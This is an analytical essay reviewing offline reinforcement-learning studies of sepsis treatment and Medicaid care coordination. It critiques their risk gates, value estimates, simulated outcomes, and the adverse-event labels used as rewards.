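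A treatment got a red flag if its estimated Q_D was at or below −0.25 and its estimated Q_R was at or below 0.75. A state got one if its median values over all 25 treatments met the same thresholds. Requiring both conditions guards against errors in either network, though in theory the two are nearly the same, since a patient who doesn't die recovers. The table gives the share of test patients with red flags at different times before the end of their records.

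| Hours before the end | Treatment flagged: died | Treatment flagged: survived | State flagged: died | State flagged: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The separation between the two groups is clear, and it grows as death approaches. But the flags miss most deaths. Even four hours before the end, 78% of the patients who died were in states without a red flag. And because far more patients survive than die, a low false alarm rate still produces a fair number of false alarms. If the patients with records at least 24 hours long had the same proportion of deaths as the whole test set, about 34 of the treatments flagged at that point would belong to patients who died and 16 to patients who lived.

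Fatemi and colleagues go further and conclude that the flagged treatments, about 12% of those given to patients a day before they died, reduced the chances of survival. The evidence for this is weaker. They aligned the records of 151 patients (77 who survived and 74 who died) at each patient's first flag, and found that the estimated values had started falling four to eight hours earlier, just as doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply. They take this as a sign that the treatment may have contributed to the decline. But doctors raise these doses when a patient is getting worse, and they may have seen something that the 44 measurements left out. According to the estimates, better treatments were also available at the time, though some may have looked better only because few similar patients had received them.

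The label "death" has a further problem, because in this study it marks the last recorded point before an imminent death, which can come hours or days before the patient dies. It also includes cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. Notes for one example patient describe the family discussing a move to comfort care. If families and doctors tend to stop treatment in certain states, the method will learn that those states end in death, whether or not further treatment could have saved anyone. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the flags on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review them. At a threshold of 25%, even a red flag is not a mathematical dead-end, and they say it should not be read as one.

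Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) extended the method in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They found the original estimates too optimistic and replaced the average outcome with an average over the worst outcomes, which raised the flags about ten hours earlier. They make no causal claims and say the method is not ready for clinical use.

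Tamboli, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment*, also learn from the records of patients who died, with a final score of +1 for survival and −1 for death. They report that their system saves 97.39% of patients, but no patient received its treatments. The figure comes from a classifier that predicts death from the patient's state, and the same classifier supplied feedback during training. By that measure, a program trained to copy the treatment of survivors saved only 43.5% of patients. The measure doesn't track actual survival, since about 90% of the patients in Fatemi and colleagues' study, which drew on the same database, survived under their real doctors.

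### Three meanings of "conservative"

Basu and colleagues call their reward "conservative", a word that can describe the label, the algorithm or the care that patients receive. A system can be conservative in any one of these ways without the others. A conservative label counts only recorded events. A conservative, or pessimistic, algorithm lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the data. Conservative care avoids unnecessary danger to the patient, for example by checking on them sooner or calling a clinician when in doubt.

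Penalising only adverse events, though cautious, may make the algorithm optimistic about untried actions. Neural networks usually start with value estimates near zero. Under a penalty-only reward the true values lie below zero, so the estimates for familiar actions fall as the network learns, while those for untried actions may stay near zero. If phoning ends up at −0.12 and leaving the member alone at −0.17, an action that no coordinator has ever taken could still be close to 0 and be chosen. Sun and colleagues showed that lowering every reward by a constant is equivalent to starting with optimistic estimates, and they used this to make a program explore a maze faster. This is useful in a maze, where trying a bad move soon corrects its estimate, but a program that learns from old records gets no such correction. In practice a network also adjusts its estimates for untried actions as it learns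 about the others, so this optimism is only a tendency, and pessimistic algorithms exist to counter it.

A cautious label can still favour a dangerous action. When the label counted only recorded emergency visits, the action that killed half the patients had the higher value.

Experiments show that pessimism does not depend on the label. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) trained about 16,000 programs on standard robotics datasets, many of them with deliberately wrong rewards: all zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. In one task, where a simulated robot has to hop forward without falling over, programs trained on the wrong rewards often hopped better than the policy that had produced the data, and sometimes better than programs trained on the true rewards.

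Li and colleagues' explanation, which they prove under certain conditions, is that a pessimistic algorithm treats leaving the recorded data as the worst possible outcome, so it learns a policy that stays among familiar states for as long as possible. The recordings of the hopping robot stopped whenever it fell, so the long recordings were those in which it stayed upright, and staying inside the data meant not falling. In another task, where every recording had the same length, programs trained on wrong rewards did at best about as well as simple imitation in most cases. Such programs also did worse on datasets that mixed many styles of behaviour, because there were many ways to stay inside the data and some were bad.

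With a penalty-only reward, an algorithm favours stopping if it gives the end of a record a future value of zero, but avoids stopping if it treats what follows the end as unknown, as in Li and colleagues' hopping task with the wrong rewards. Neither is right for every patient, because a short intensive care record may mean that the patient died or that she recovered quickly and went home. A program that simply favoured long records would favour long stays.

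It also makes success harder to interpret. Nearly all the rewards in the Waymark data are zero, as in one of Li and colleagues' wrong-reward tests. A pessimistic program could produce sensible recommendations from such data mainly by staying close to what coordinators already do. Li and colleagues suggest training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the right ones, to distinguish the effect of the reward from the effect of the data. A health plan could do the same by shuffling its event labels and checking whether the recommendations change.

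Pessimism does not guarantee cautious care either. If the recorded practice was dangerous, staying close to it is dangerous too, and Li and colleagues warn that with unfavourable data even the correct reward may not lead to the right behaviour. Safe actions can also be rare in the data. Fatemi and colleagues point out that if every estimate starts at −1, the method will classify treatments it has never seen as dead-ends. If coordinators seldom made home visits because they were short of cars, a sufficiently pessimistic program would recommend against home visits, although a visit might be the most cautious response to a member who has stopped answering her phone. Zhao makes the general point that an algorithm's conservatism is evidence about its statistical behaviour and does not establish clinical safety.

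Care can be cautious without a cautious label or a pessimistic algorithm. A nurse who sends every member with chest pain to a clinician that day is following a cautious policy, and she needs no reward or value estimate to do so.

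## What did the Medicaid care-coordination studies do and find?

In 2025, researchers at Waymark published four papers about learning care-coordination decisions from the company's records. Three use the same 2.77 million decisions and a reward that only penalises acute events. The fourth uses records from 3,175 members and the mixed reward, which includes bonuses. The researchers used only past records, so they did not test any recommendations on members.

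Waymark was evaluating its own programme. Basu and colleagues declare in the fourth paper that all six of them work for the company, which provides the services they studied. The results could still be right, but outsiders can't easily check them because Waymark releases its code without the patient records.

### How the risk gate works

HACO (hybrid adaptive conformal offline reinforcement learning) is the simplest of the four systems. Basu and colleagues built it from 2,772,392 decisions about 168,126 members.

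HACO relies on a *risk gate*, a filter that removes situations or actions whose predicted event risk exceeds a threshold. The gate works like this:

1. The program splits the decisions by date. It uses 70% for training, 15% for setting the threshold and 15% for testing.
2. On the training data, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the chance of an event after each decision. The basic version has two inputs, which are the decision's position in the member's record and the reward for the previous decision.
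3. It applies this model to the second set of decisions and picks the threshold τ so that a share 1 − α of the predictions fall at or below it. With α at 0.10, τ came out at 0.0377.
4. It removes every decision with a predicted risk of 3.77% or more. Basu and colleagues call what remains the *safe set*.
5. On the safe set, it trains a second model to predict which of the nine actions the coordinator chose. That model is the policy.

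Basu and colleagues say that the last step gives priority to actions followed by higher rewards, but the fitting procedure they describe is ordinary imitation of the coordinators. If the step does nothing more, the negative reward affects the policy only by determining which records to leave out.

The risk model is fairly accurate. Given one decision followed by an event and one not, it assigns the higher risk to the first about 81% of the time. This may be too good for a model with two simple inputs. In the invented eight-week record, the 30-day rule penalised the week 2 decision for an emergency visit on Thursday of week 3. A model that used the "previous reward" to predict risk on Monday of week 3 would therefore be using information about a visit that hadn't happened yet. Whether this happened in the Waymark data depends on whether the outcome window was longer than the gap between decisions,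 and "near-term" is too vague to show whether it was.

The threshold is also easy to misread. Basu and colleagues describe α as a target risk level, but it actually sets the share of situations to discard. Imagine 1,000 decisions in order of predicted risk. With α at 0.10, the gate removes about 100 from the risky end. If a bad flu season doubled everyone's risk and the team reset the threshold, the gate would again remove about 100. The figure of 3.77% is where the cut happened to fall, and nobody chose it as a tolerable risk. (On the full dataset the gate removed 12.1% rather than 10%, presumably because the decisions used to set the threshold differed a little from the rest.)

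The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. If future situations resemble the ones used to set the threshold, the method guarantees that about 90% of them will pass the gate. It gives no guarantee about how many of those will lead to an emergency visit.

Lowering α loosens the gate, although Basu and colleagues write that it makes the gate stricter. Under their formula, an α of 0.05 keeps 95% of situations, compared with 90% at an α of 0.10. In an appendix to their later paper on outreach costs, they prove that lowering α can't lower the threshold, but they repeat the mistake in the main text. A manager who lowered α to be careful would let more high-risk situations through.

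### Where the lower event rate comes from

An event followed 1.82% of all decisions but only 1.15% of those in the safe set. The second figure is lower because it leaves out the situations that the model rated as riskiest. Both figures describe care that coordinators had already given, so the gate didn't prevent any of these events, though Basu and colleagues present the relative reduction of 36.8% as its safety impact.

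The published figures imply that if events followed 1.15% of the 87.9% of decisions that passed the gate, they followed about 6.7% of the decisions that didn't. The discarded eighth of the data therefore contains about 44% of all the penalised decisions, and the policy learns nothing from it.

The gate also can't compare actions, because the risk model doesn't take the action as an input. If the member with diabetes has a predicted risk of 5%, that figure is the same whether the coordinator texts her, visits her or refers her to a clinician, so the gate rejects all nine actions together. This differs from Basu and colleagues' description, in which, when several reasonable actions are available, the gate suppresses only those that exceed the risk tolerance. For this member, HACO has either no recommendation or one that it learned from people at lower risk.

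A program may be right to give no advice about the riskiest members and leave them to experienced staff. But the team then needs a rule for handing those members over, and should describe the gate as a limit on when the program gives advice.

It's unclear whether the gate selects the sickest people. Only about 1.8% of decisions can directly follow a penalised one, because only about 1.8% are penalised. If the model's only other input is the position in the record, most of the 12.1% of decisions that were discarded must have been discarded because of their position, perhaps because they were the first contacts with new members. Basu and colleagues also tried versions with more information about each member, which may have selected different situations.

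### Policies with almost the same value

For comparison, Basu and colleagues trained an imitation policy without the gate. It predicted the coordinator's choice 11.1% of the time, the same rate as random guessing among nine actions. HACO and the imitation policy had similar values in fitted Q evaluation on a sample of 20,000 decisions.

The feasibility-guided paper, which gives each demographic group its own threshold, also found little difference between policies. Its new policy, HACO and imitation all had estimated values near −0.166. It attributes this to rare penalties and simple member features. Both probably contribute, since rare events make small differences hard to detect and, with few features, many members can't be told apart.

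The appendix to that paper suggests a more basic reason. It lists the strongest influences on the policy's choices, and none of the coefficients is larger than 0.004. A change of one standard deviation in a member's age changes the relative odds of any two actions by about half a percent at most. The policy therefore recommends practically the same mix of actions to everybody. If the other policies do too, they are nearly the same policy, and their values should be nearly the same.

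Coordinators very likely consider the member when choosing between a text and a referral to a clinician. The features may leave out what coordinators respond to, or the de-identified action codes may not match what coordinators did. Either problem would need fixing before anyone could learn much from these records about which action suits which member.

The feasibility-guided paper also includes neural network estimates of policy value, some of them positive and as high as 4.2. No policy can have a positive value when no reward exceeds zero. The positive estimates may come from errors in the evaluation, since each round of fitted Q evaluation trains on the previous round's estimates and a neural network's mistakes can build up.

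The positive values could also come from a change in the reward's scale, since the paper lists a setting for normalising rewards. If the program subtracted the average reward from every reward, each decision without an event would score slightly above zero, and these small amounts would add up over a record. The positive values then wouldn't be errors, but they would be on a different scale from −0.166 and not comparable with it.

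### An estimated value of zero

The third system, which Basu and colleagues call TTL+ITD ("test-time learning" and "inference-time deliberation"), addresses the cost of outreach. Both parts adjust recommendations at the time of use, without retraining the policy.

Test-time learning compares the member's situation with the most similar ones in the records, 200 of them in the main run. Deliberation then gives each action a score:

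score = average Q − β × spread of Q − λ × predicted risk − λ_cost × effort.

Several models, each trained on a different sample of records, estimate the action's value, Q, and the spread measures how much their estimates differ. Effort is staff time multiplied by the wage, plus travel. Managers can adjust β, λ and λ_cost to change the weight on uncertainty, risk and staff time.

Unlike HACO's, this system's risk model takes the action as an input, so a text and a visit can have different predicted risks. The system also sets a local threshold for each action. It predicts the action's risk in each of the 200 similar situations and uses a high percentile of those predictions, such as the 90th, as the threshold. It blocks the action if this member's predicted risk is at or above the threshold.

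With logistic regression, however, the local threshold still can't distinguish between actions. The model adds a contribution from the member's state, f(s), to one from the action, g(a), and converts the sum into a probability. The same g(a) goes into the risks of the member and all 200 neighbours, so it cancels out when the program compares them. The program blocks an action if f(s) is at or above the 90th percentile of the neighbours' f(s) values, so either all nine actions pass or all nine fail, as in HACO. Basu and colleagues don't discuss this consequence, but they offer a tree-based risk model as an alternative, which could avoid the problem.

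Their main comparison gives these results:

| Policy | Estimated value | Effort cost, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cheapest action | −0.173 | |
| One threshold for everyone | −0.169 | 3.9 |
| Deliberation without local thresholds | −0.166 | |
| Imitation | −0.165 | 17.1 |
| Conservative Q-learning, a standard pessimistic algorithm | −0.149 | |
| Local thresholds without deliberation | −0.000 | |
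| TTL+ITD | −0.000 | 0.05 |

Basu and colleagues point out that when every reward is zero or negative, a value of zero corresponds to "eliminating observed harms". They conclude that TTL+ITD would avoid the penalised outcomes with a tiny fraction of the usual effort. They suggest that once these harms are avoided, managers can concentrate on how much staff time to use.

The estimate, which rounds to zero, is not believable. A true value of zero would mean no events. The unrounded estimate is about −0.00007, which would mean avoiding more than 99.9% of the penalties expected under imitation. No schedule of texts, calls and visits could prevent that many emergencies, because some members will have appendicitis or a car accident whatever the coordinator does.

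The effort figure is just as strange. An appendix table shows what happens as the penalty on effort rises:

| Penalty on effort (λ_cost) | Estimated value | Effort cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.131 | 16.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.147 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | −0.151 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.153 | 1.01 |
| 2 | −0.153 | 1.00 |

The cost levels off at 1, which Basu and colleagues describe as the policy settling on the lowest-cost kinds of contact. Unless the units differ, a program could average 0.05 only by doing nothing about 95% of the time. The main result also comes from a run with no penalty on effort, but in the appendix the same setting gives a cost of 16 and a value of −0.131, so the two sets of results can't both describe the same policy.

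The local thresholds are the most likely source of the error, because only the two policies that use them reach zero. A policy's estimated value in a given situation is the sum, over the nine actions, of each action's probability times its Q. If the program blocks all nine actions and sets their probabilities to zero, the estimated value and the expected effort are both zero, which could explain both odd numbers.

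The rule may often block all nine actions at the start of a member's record, which is where the evaluation takes its values. Little is known about a new member, so her 200 nearest neighbours may look identical to her. Her predicted risk would then equal the threshold, and the rule blocks an action when the two are equal. This is a guess about how the code behaves, but Waymark could check it by counting the situations in which the rule blocks all nine actions.

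The other values in the comparison are easier to explain, because they seem to depend on how many rounds of fitted Q evaluation were run, which is another weakness in the estimates. The method starts from zero, and each round takes in one more future decision. The main comparison used 15 rounds, while the sensitivity tests used six to eight. The imitation policy scored −0.165 in the main comparison and −0.068 or −0.090 in the sensitivity tests. If the last two come from six and eight rounds, all three figures are about −0.011 per round. The estimate seems to be the average penalty per decision multiplied by the number of decisions counted, so values from runs of different lengths aren't comparable.

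The appendix table is more believable than the headline, provided that all its rows used the same number of rounds. In the table, adding a small penalty on effort cuts effort by about 93% and increases the expected penalties by about 12%. A health plan might accept or refuse that trade, but its managers wouldn't know about it if they believed the headline result.

### A modelled fall in acute events

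The fourth study is closer to a clinical evaluation. Its nine actions are kinds of help rather than ways of making contact, and they include mental health support, help with food or housing, and watchful waiting. Basu and colleagues used records from 3,175 Medicaid members in Virginia and Washington who were in care management in 2023 and 2024. A prediction model had selected these members as likely to need acute care, and 51.7% had visited an emergency department in the previous six months.

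The learning algorithm is SARSA, named after the five things it uses in each update: state, action, reward, next state and next action. It moves its estimate for an action towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the coordinator actually took there. The estimate therefore assumes that coordinators will carry on as usual after this decision. Basu and colleagues regard this as a safety feature, because it keeps recommendations in line with actual practice and avoids drastic departures from it. But the program then recommends the action with the highest estimate, which may be one that coordinators hardly ever choose.

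Basu and colleagues trained the program on 2,222 members, tuned it on 635 and kept 318 for testing. They couldn't observe what would have happened to those 318 under different advice, so they simulated it. To do this, they trained a second neural network, the transition model, on the records to predict how a member's state tends to change after each kind of help. For each test member, they simulated one course of events under the coordinators' decisions and another under SARSA's recommendations.

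In the simulations, the rate of acute events was 58% under usual practice and 46% under SARSA, a difference of 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 21.8). That is one event prevented for about every eight members.

The interval comes from resampling the patients 1,000 times, so it shows how much the result might vary with a different group of patients. It doesn't account for errors in the transition model's estimates of what each kind of help does. On average, the model's predicted probabilities differed from the observed rates by 8 percentage points, which is large compared with the 12-point difference between the policies. Some of that error will cancel because the same model simulated both policies, but it won't cancel where the policies recommend different things and the model predicts the results of one less accurately.

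Basu and colleagues compare their result with two earlier community health worker programmes, one of which needed to help 6 people for one to benefit, and the other 15. Those figures come from randomised trials in which people received the help, so they are much stronger evidence than a simulation.

### How the advice changed

SARSA's recommendations were very different from what coordinators had done:

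| Kind of help | Usual practice | SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic condition management | 36% | 54% |
| Substance use support | under 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health support | 34% | 4% |
| Housing assistance | 10% | 3% |
| Food assistance | 9% | 1% |

These are large departures for an algorithm that Basu and colleagues chose because it would stay close to practice. The rise in substance use support also weakens the main result, because the transition model had to predict what follows this action from almost no examples. Coordinators had recorded it in fewer than one in a thousand decisions, while SARSA recommended it in about a quarter, more than 260 times as often.

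Basu and colleagues argue that the shift reflects patterns in the data and doesn't mean the program undervalues mental health care. They reviewed charts where coordinators had offered mental health support and SARSA had recommended substance use support. In many of these cases, they say, substance use was contributing to the member's anxiety or depression, and usual practice had treated the symptoms without addressing the substance use.

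This is plausible for some members. A fifth of the group had a substance use disorder, and it would be surprising if almost none of them needed help with it. But coordinators may have given this help and recorded it as mental health support, in which case part of the shift is a change of label.

The chart review can't settle whether SARSA's advice was better than the coordinators'. Two reviewers looked for reasons why SARSA and the coordinators disagreed in 200 cases. They listed seven areas in which SARSA recognised members' needs better and none in which the coordinators did. The reviewers agreed well with each other, but their task was to explain the disagreements, not to judge which advice was better without knowing its source.

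Some of those findings also fit poorly with SARSA's recommendations. The reviewers credit SARSA with connecting poor housing to breathing problems and lack of food to diabetes, and they attribute 65% of the reduction in events to cases involving such links between medical and social needs. But SARSA recommended help with food or housing only 4% of the time, compared with 19% for the coordinators, even though 23% of the group lacked reliable food and 27% had unstable housing. The reviewers also say SARSA recommended housing help and chronic condition care together, but it can choose only one action at a time.

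The mixed reward may explain part of the fall in food and housing assistance, because a member who eats better but goes to hospital just as often adds little to the reward. The study didn't test this by training the program with a different reward.

### The claim that nobody did worse

Basu and colleagues report that the number needed to harm was infinite, which they say indicates "no cases of worsened outcomes" from following SARSA. The number needed to harm is how many people must receive a treatment for one additional person to be harmed. When a treatment lowers the average event rate, the formula doesn't give a finite number, and people sometimes write "infinite" instead.

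An infinite number needed to harm doesn't show that every member did as well or better. If SARSA's advice prevented an event for 50 of the 318 members and caused one for 12 others, there would still be 38 fewer events, and the number needed to harm would still be infinite. The paired simulations could at least show how many members the model predicted would do worse, but Basu and colleagues report only the averages.

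Their own results for low-risk members are compatible with a small average increase in events. The estimate was one event prevented for every 23.4 members, with an interval from 11.2 to infinity and a P value of 0.08. An infinite number needed to treat means no benefit. Converted to percentage points, and assuming the interval is roughly symmetric, the result ranges from a reduction of about 8.9 points to an increase of about 0.4.

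### Hidden reasons for a coordinator's choice

The largest threat to the 12-point estimate is confounding, because coordinators act partly on information that nobody writes down. The same problem makes home visits look harmful in old records. If coordinators offered mental health support mainly to members who sounded desperate on the phone, the transition model would predict more hospital visits after such support, and SARSA would look better for avoiding it.

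Basu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of outcomes with a model of how coordinators choose actions. The estimate is sound if either model is right. They estimated a reduction of 11.2 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 20.6, and concluded that unmeasured confounding is unlikely to have changed the result much.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because both models rely on the recorded variables and neither can correct for an unrecorded one, such as tone of voice. The two analyses can therefore agree closely and still share the same bias. In the paper's more careful limitations section, Basu and colleagues say that the method may not fully account for unmeasured factors that change over time, and that a randomised trial would provide stronger evidence.

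The same group has since tried to deal with confounding more directly in a newer system called PEARL, which Basu, Sheth and Patel describe in *Measuring and reducing intervention misalignment in next best action selection*. They compare periods with and without care management for the same patient, using administrative changes such as enrolment in a new programme as a natural experiment. This removes confounding from constant differences between patients, but it can't remove all confounding from changes in a patient's life.

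A recommendation counted as misaligned if another kind of help would lower the predicted chance of an acute event within 90 days by at least 2 percentage points. Among 6,995 test patients, 27.0% of existing choices were misaligned, compared with 2.0% of PEARL's. Conservative Q-learning, the pessimistic algorithm from the TTL+ITD comparison, did worse than existing practice, with 32.0% misaligned.

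PEARL's advantage depends on the 2-point cut-off. With a 1-point cut-off, 81.3% of its choices were misaligned, which was worse than existing practice. Basu and colleagues had specified in advance that such a reversal would count as a major limitation, and they report it as one. The test also relies on predicted events in past records. The researchers plan a stepped-wedge randomised trial, in which groups start using the system at different times in random order.

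## What does a recorded event capture, and what does it miss?

The Medicaid studies all evaluate outreach by recorded emergency visits and hospital admissions. These events are good measures because they are usually serious for the patient and expensive for the plan, and each has a date that an auditor can check.

The record is most reliable for conditions that nearly always bring people to hospital, such as strokes, broken hips and severe complications of diabetes. If the member with diabetes runs out of insulin and becomes dangerously ill, her illness will almost certainly appear in the claims, because the hospital has to send a bill to get paid, whether or not anyone admits a mistake.

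Nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay among their Medicare residents, according to a September 2025 report by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services. The report is included in *Adverse Events*, the office's list of its reports on the subject. A count of hospital admissions would have included the unreported falls.

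### Harm that staff do not record

Hospitals keep good records of patients' stays but poor records of harm caused by care. Researchers usually look for it in charts with a *trigger tool*, a list of clues such as a dose of an antidote or a drug stopped suddenly. Nurses search the charts for these clues, and a doctor then reads the flagged charts and decides whether care harmed the patient.

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) reviewed the medical records of a random sample of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people. It found 299 harm events among 192 patients, or 25% of the sample. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, used a similar method on 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 and found at least one adverse event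 in 23.6% of the admissions.

HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their own incident reports or surveillance systems had picked up the events in its sample. It concluded in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) that the hospitals had missed half of them, often because they defined harm narrowly. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals answered questions in 2023 about 266 of the events, and that their systems had missed 49% of these. The inspectors couldn't tell for another 16%, which leaves 94 events (35%) that the hospitals had definitely captured. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

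Even fewer events reach anyone outside the hospital. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of those 94 events. Hospitals reported five of the 15 and voluntarily reported seven others. A designer who relied on external reports would therefore have had 12 of the 266 events.

Billing codes can capture even fewer events. Medicare withholds extra payment for certain conditions that patients acquire in hospital, and five of the 299 events were on that list. Only one of the five appeared on the hospital's claim with a code that Medicare could recognise, so a reward built from the list and the claims would have penalised only one of the 299 events.

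Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of detecting adverse events, using 795 patients' records from October 2004 at three large hospitals. They found 393 adverse events. The trigger tool detected 354, the Patient Safety Indicators (a federal set of billing-code rules) detected 35, and voluntary reports detected four. At one hospital, a separate team also read everything available about each patient, which let Classen and colleagues estimate how often each method was wrong.

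Those error rates affect how much a program can learn. If a method flags a share s of harmed patients and a share f of unharmed ones, then

recorded harm rate = f + (s − f) × true harm rate.

If s and f are the same for both treatments, which is often untrue, the recorded difference between them is therefore the real difference multiplied by s − f. The better treatment still has the lower recorded rate, but the difference is harder to detect. The last two columns of the table below apply this to the published error rates, for a treatment that cuts the true harm rate from 33% to 30%.

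| Method | Harmed patients flagged | Unharmed patients flagged | Share of the difference left | Patients needed per treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 94.9% | 0% | 95% | about 4,100 |
| Utah/Missouri codes, a broader set of billing codes | 46.6% | 9.9% | 37% | about 22,000 |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 5.8% | 1.5% | 4% | about 260,000 |
| Voluntary reports | 0% | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

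The broader set of codes raises more false alarms than the Patient Safety Indicators, but it is far more useful because it finds eight times as many harmed patients. A designer who picks the label with the fewest false alarms could end up with almost no information.

These records are more than 20 years old, and the three hospitals had unusually strong safety programmes, so the exact figures may not hold today. But a study of a large Texas health system found a similar pattern. Voluntary reports and the Patient Safety Indicators would have found less than 5% of the adverse events that arose in hospital, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet (2014), a federal patient-safety site.

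Counting hospital admissions would miss many adverse events. Of the 299 events in HHS OIG's sample, 51 made a hospital stay longer, which creates no new admission. Reviewers classed only 18 as causing a later admission, though some of the 30 most serious events may also have led to one.

### Visits that were not harm

The sore throat visit in the invented eight-week record is an error in the other direction, because the indicator penalised a decision for a visit that got the member treated. A coordinator who told a member with chest pain to go to hospital at once would be giving good advice, but the resulting visit would also be penalised.

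Basu and colleagues write that programmes like Waymark's aim to reduce "avoidable utilization", but their label counts any unplanned visit or admission. "Avoidable" is ambiguous too. A patient may not have needed urgent care at all, or she may have needed it but could have got it from a clinic with a free appointment. Or she may have needed the emergency department only because she had gone without her inhaler for a month. A coordinator would need to respond differently in each case.

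A health plan that wants to sort these visits automatically often has little more than the diagnosis on the claim, which the hospital assigns after examining the patient. Suppose 100 members ring with chest pain. Ten are having a heart attack, and 90 have heartburn or a strained muscle. All 100 should go to hospital, because nobody can tell them apart over the phone. If the plan uses the final diagnosis to penalise "avoidable" visits, it penalises 90 of the 100 correct decisions. A program trained on this label could learn to keep people with chest pain at home.

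A fairer classification would use what the patient and the coordinator knew at the time, including the symptoms, the hour and whether a clinic was open. That information is more likely to be in call records and triage notes than in claims. HACO's published results don't separate needless visits from visits caused by poor access to other care or visits that were good decisions, so the size of this error in the Waymark data is unknown.

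### Harm that no available decision would have prevented

Some recorded events are real harms that staff could not have prevented. Doctors reviewing events for HHS OIG put 56% of them in this group, and could give more than one reason for each. In about half of these cases, staff had followed proper procedures. In 36%, the patient's poor health made the event likely, and in 11%, the doctors judged that the harm was foreseeable but acceptable given the alternatives.

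A 76-year-old with lymphoma had chemotherapy before a stem cell transplant and developed a peeling rash, diarrhoea and pneumonia. A penalty-only reward that counted all three would score the treatment at −3 and give it no credit for treating the cancer.

Penalising only preventable events would avoid this, but reviewers differ widely on how many events are preventable. The Massachusetts doctors judged 22.7% of their events preventable, compared with 43% in HHS OIG's sample and the vast majority in the Texas study. Different patients and definitions probably explain part of the gap. The judgements are also uncertain. HHS OIG's doctors rated only 14 of the 299 events clearly preventable and nine clearly not preventable. They rated 273 either "likely" preventable or "likely" not preventable, and HHS OIG warns that hindsight may have biased the doctors.

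Classen and colleagues didn't rate preventability, partly because they believed that all adverse events may ultimately be preventable. That makes sense for safety researchers, who want to know what medicine might one day avoid. For a program that recommends outreach, the narrower question is whether one of its nine actions would have prevented the event. For example, a nurse can prevent a pressure sore by turning a patient in bed, which a coordinator can't do by text message.

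### Late harm and unequal harm

One patient in HHS OIG's sample went home after a hip replacement. Ten days after discharge, a clinic found pus at the wound, and on day 15 the patient was readmitted so surgeons could replace the infected implant. Counting readmissions only within 7 days of discharge, rather than 30, would miss this one.

Missing an event that occurs after a decision's reward window matters less if the record continues. If a coordinator makes a decision every week, a later readmission falls in a later window and still lowers the return from the earlier decisions. In a hospital dataset that stops at discharge, there is no later decision, so an infection that appears after discharge never affects the reward.

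A single fixed penalty also ignores how badly each event hurt the patient. HHS OIG graded its 299 events as follows:

| Result of the harm | Events |
|---|---|
| Temporary harm that needed treatment | 184 |
| Longer stay, more intensive care, transfer or another admission | 85 |
| Permanent harm | 11 |
| Treatment needed to keep the patient alive | 8 |
| Contributed to death | 11 |

With a penalty of −1 for each event, the 11 deaths make up less than 4% of the total penalty. A policy that prevented 12 skin tears and caused 11 more deaths would improve its score. A designer could give each grade its own penalty, but would then have to choose weights, which a simple indicator was supposed to avoid.

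### Benefits that score zero

Better records could reduce most of the errors above, but the reward would still leave out some benefits. Pain relief, a secure tenancy, treatment for depression and trust in the coordinator all score zero unless they change the number of acute events.

Even careful chart review counts only the harms that its definition of an adverse event includes. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the Massachusetts study defined an adverse event as an unintended physical injury from medical care, and Classen and colleagues used almost the same definition. Fear, humiliation and months of poor sleep don't count under either definition, so a program penalized only for adverse events would have no incentive to relieve them, even if every adverse event were detected.

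One patient in HHS OIG's sample, recovering from a knee replacement, received four doses of oxycodone and one of tramadol, both opioids, within four hours. The patient became dizzy, with dangerously low blood pressure, and stayed in the hospital an extra day. HHS OIG's reviewers judged the dose excessive, and a program would be right to learn to give less.

But the reward doesn't tell the program when to stop reducing the dose. Suppose a dose x brings pain relief worth B(x) and carries a risk R(x) of an adverse event, with a penalty of c. A doctor would want to maximise

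B(x) − c × R(x).

A penalty-only reward contains only the second part, −c × R(x). If the risk rises with every dose, giving no opioid scores best, unless untreated pain itself leads to a recorded event. A needed dose would lower the score, just as an excessive one would.

In care coordination, the equivalent is help that improves a member's life without keeping her out of hospital, such as restoring her food benefits in the earlier example. SARSA's recommendations shifted away from housing and food help, but nobody has tested whether its reward caused this shift.

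The data may already record some benefits. Basu and colleagues report observing members' engagement as well as their use of care after each decision, but they define the adverse outcome by use of care alone. A kept appointment or a reply to a text is a weak measure of trust, and a program rewarded for replies might learn to send texts that are easy to answer. Surveys of pain, mood and housing would measure more of what matters to members, but the plan would have to pay for them, and those in the most trouble may be the least likely to reply.

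### Care that nobody gave

Patients are also harmed when they don't get the care they need. HHS OIG's definition of an adverse event includes failure to provide needed care. One 89-year-old patient needed surgery to remove dead tissue from the small intestine, and staff delayed it unnecessarily for five days. The patient developed septic shock and died. Another patient, who couldn't move unaided, got two pressure sores because staff didn't turn the patient regularly.

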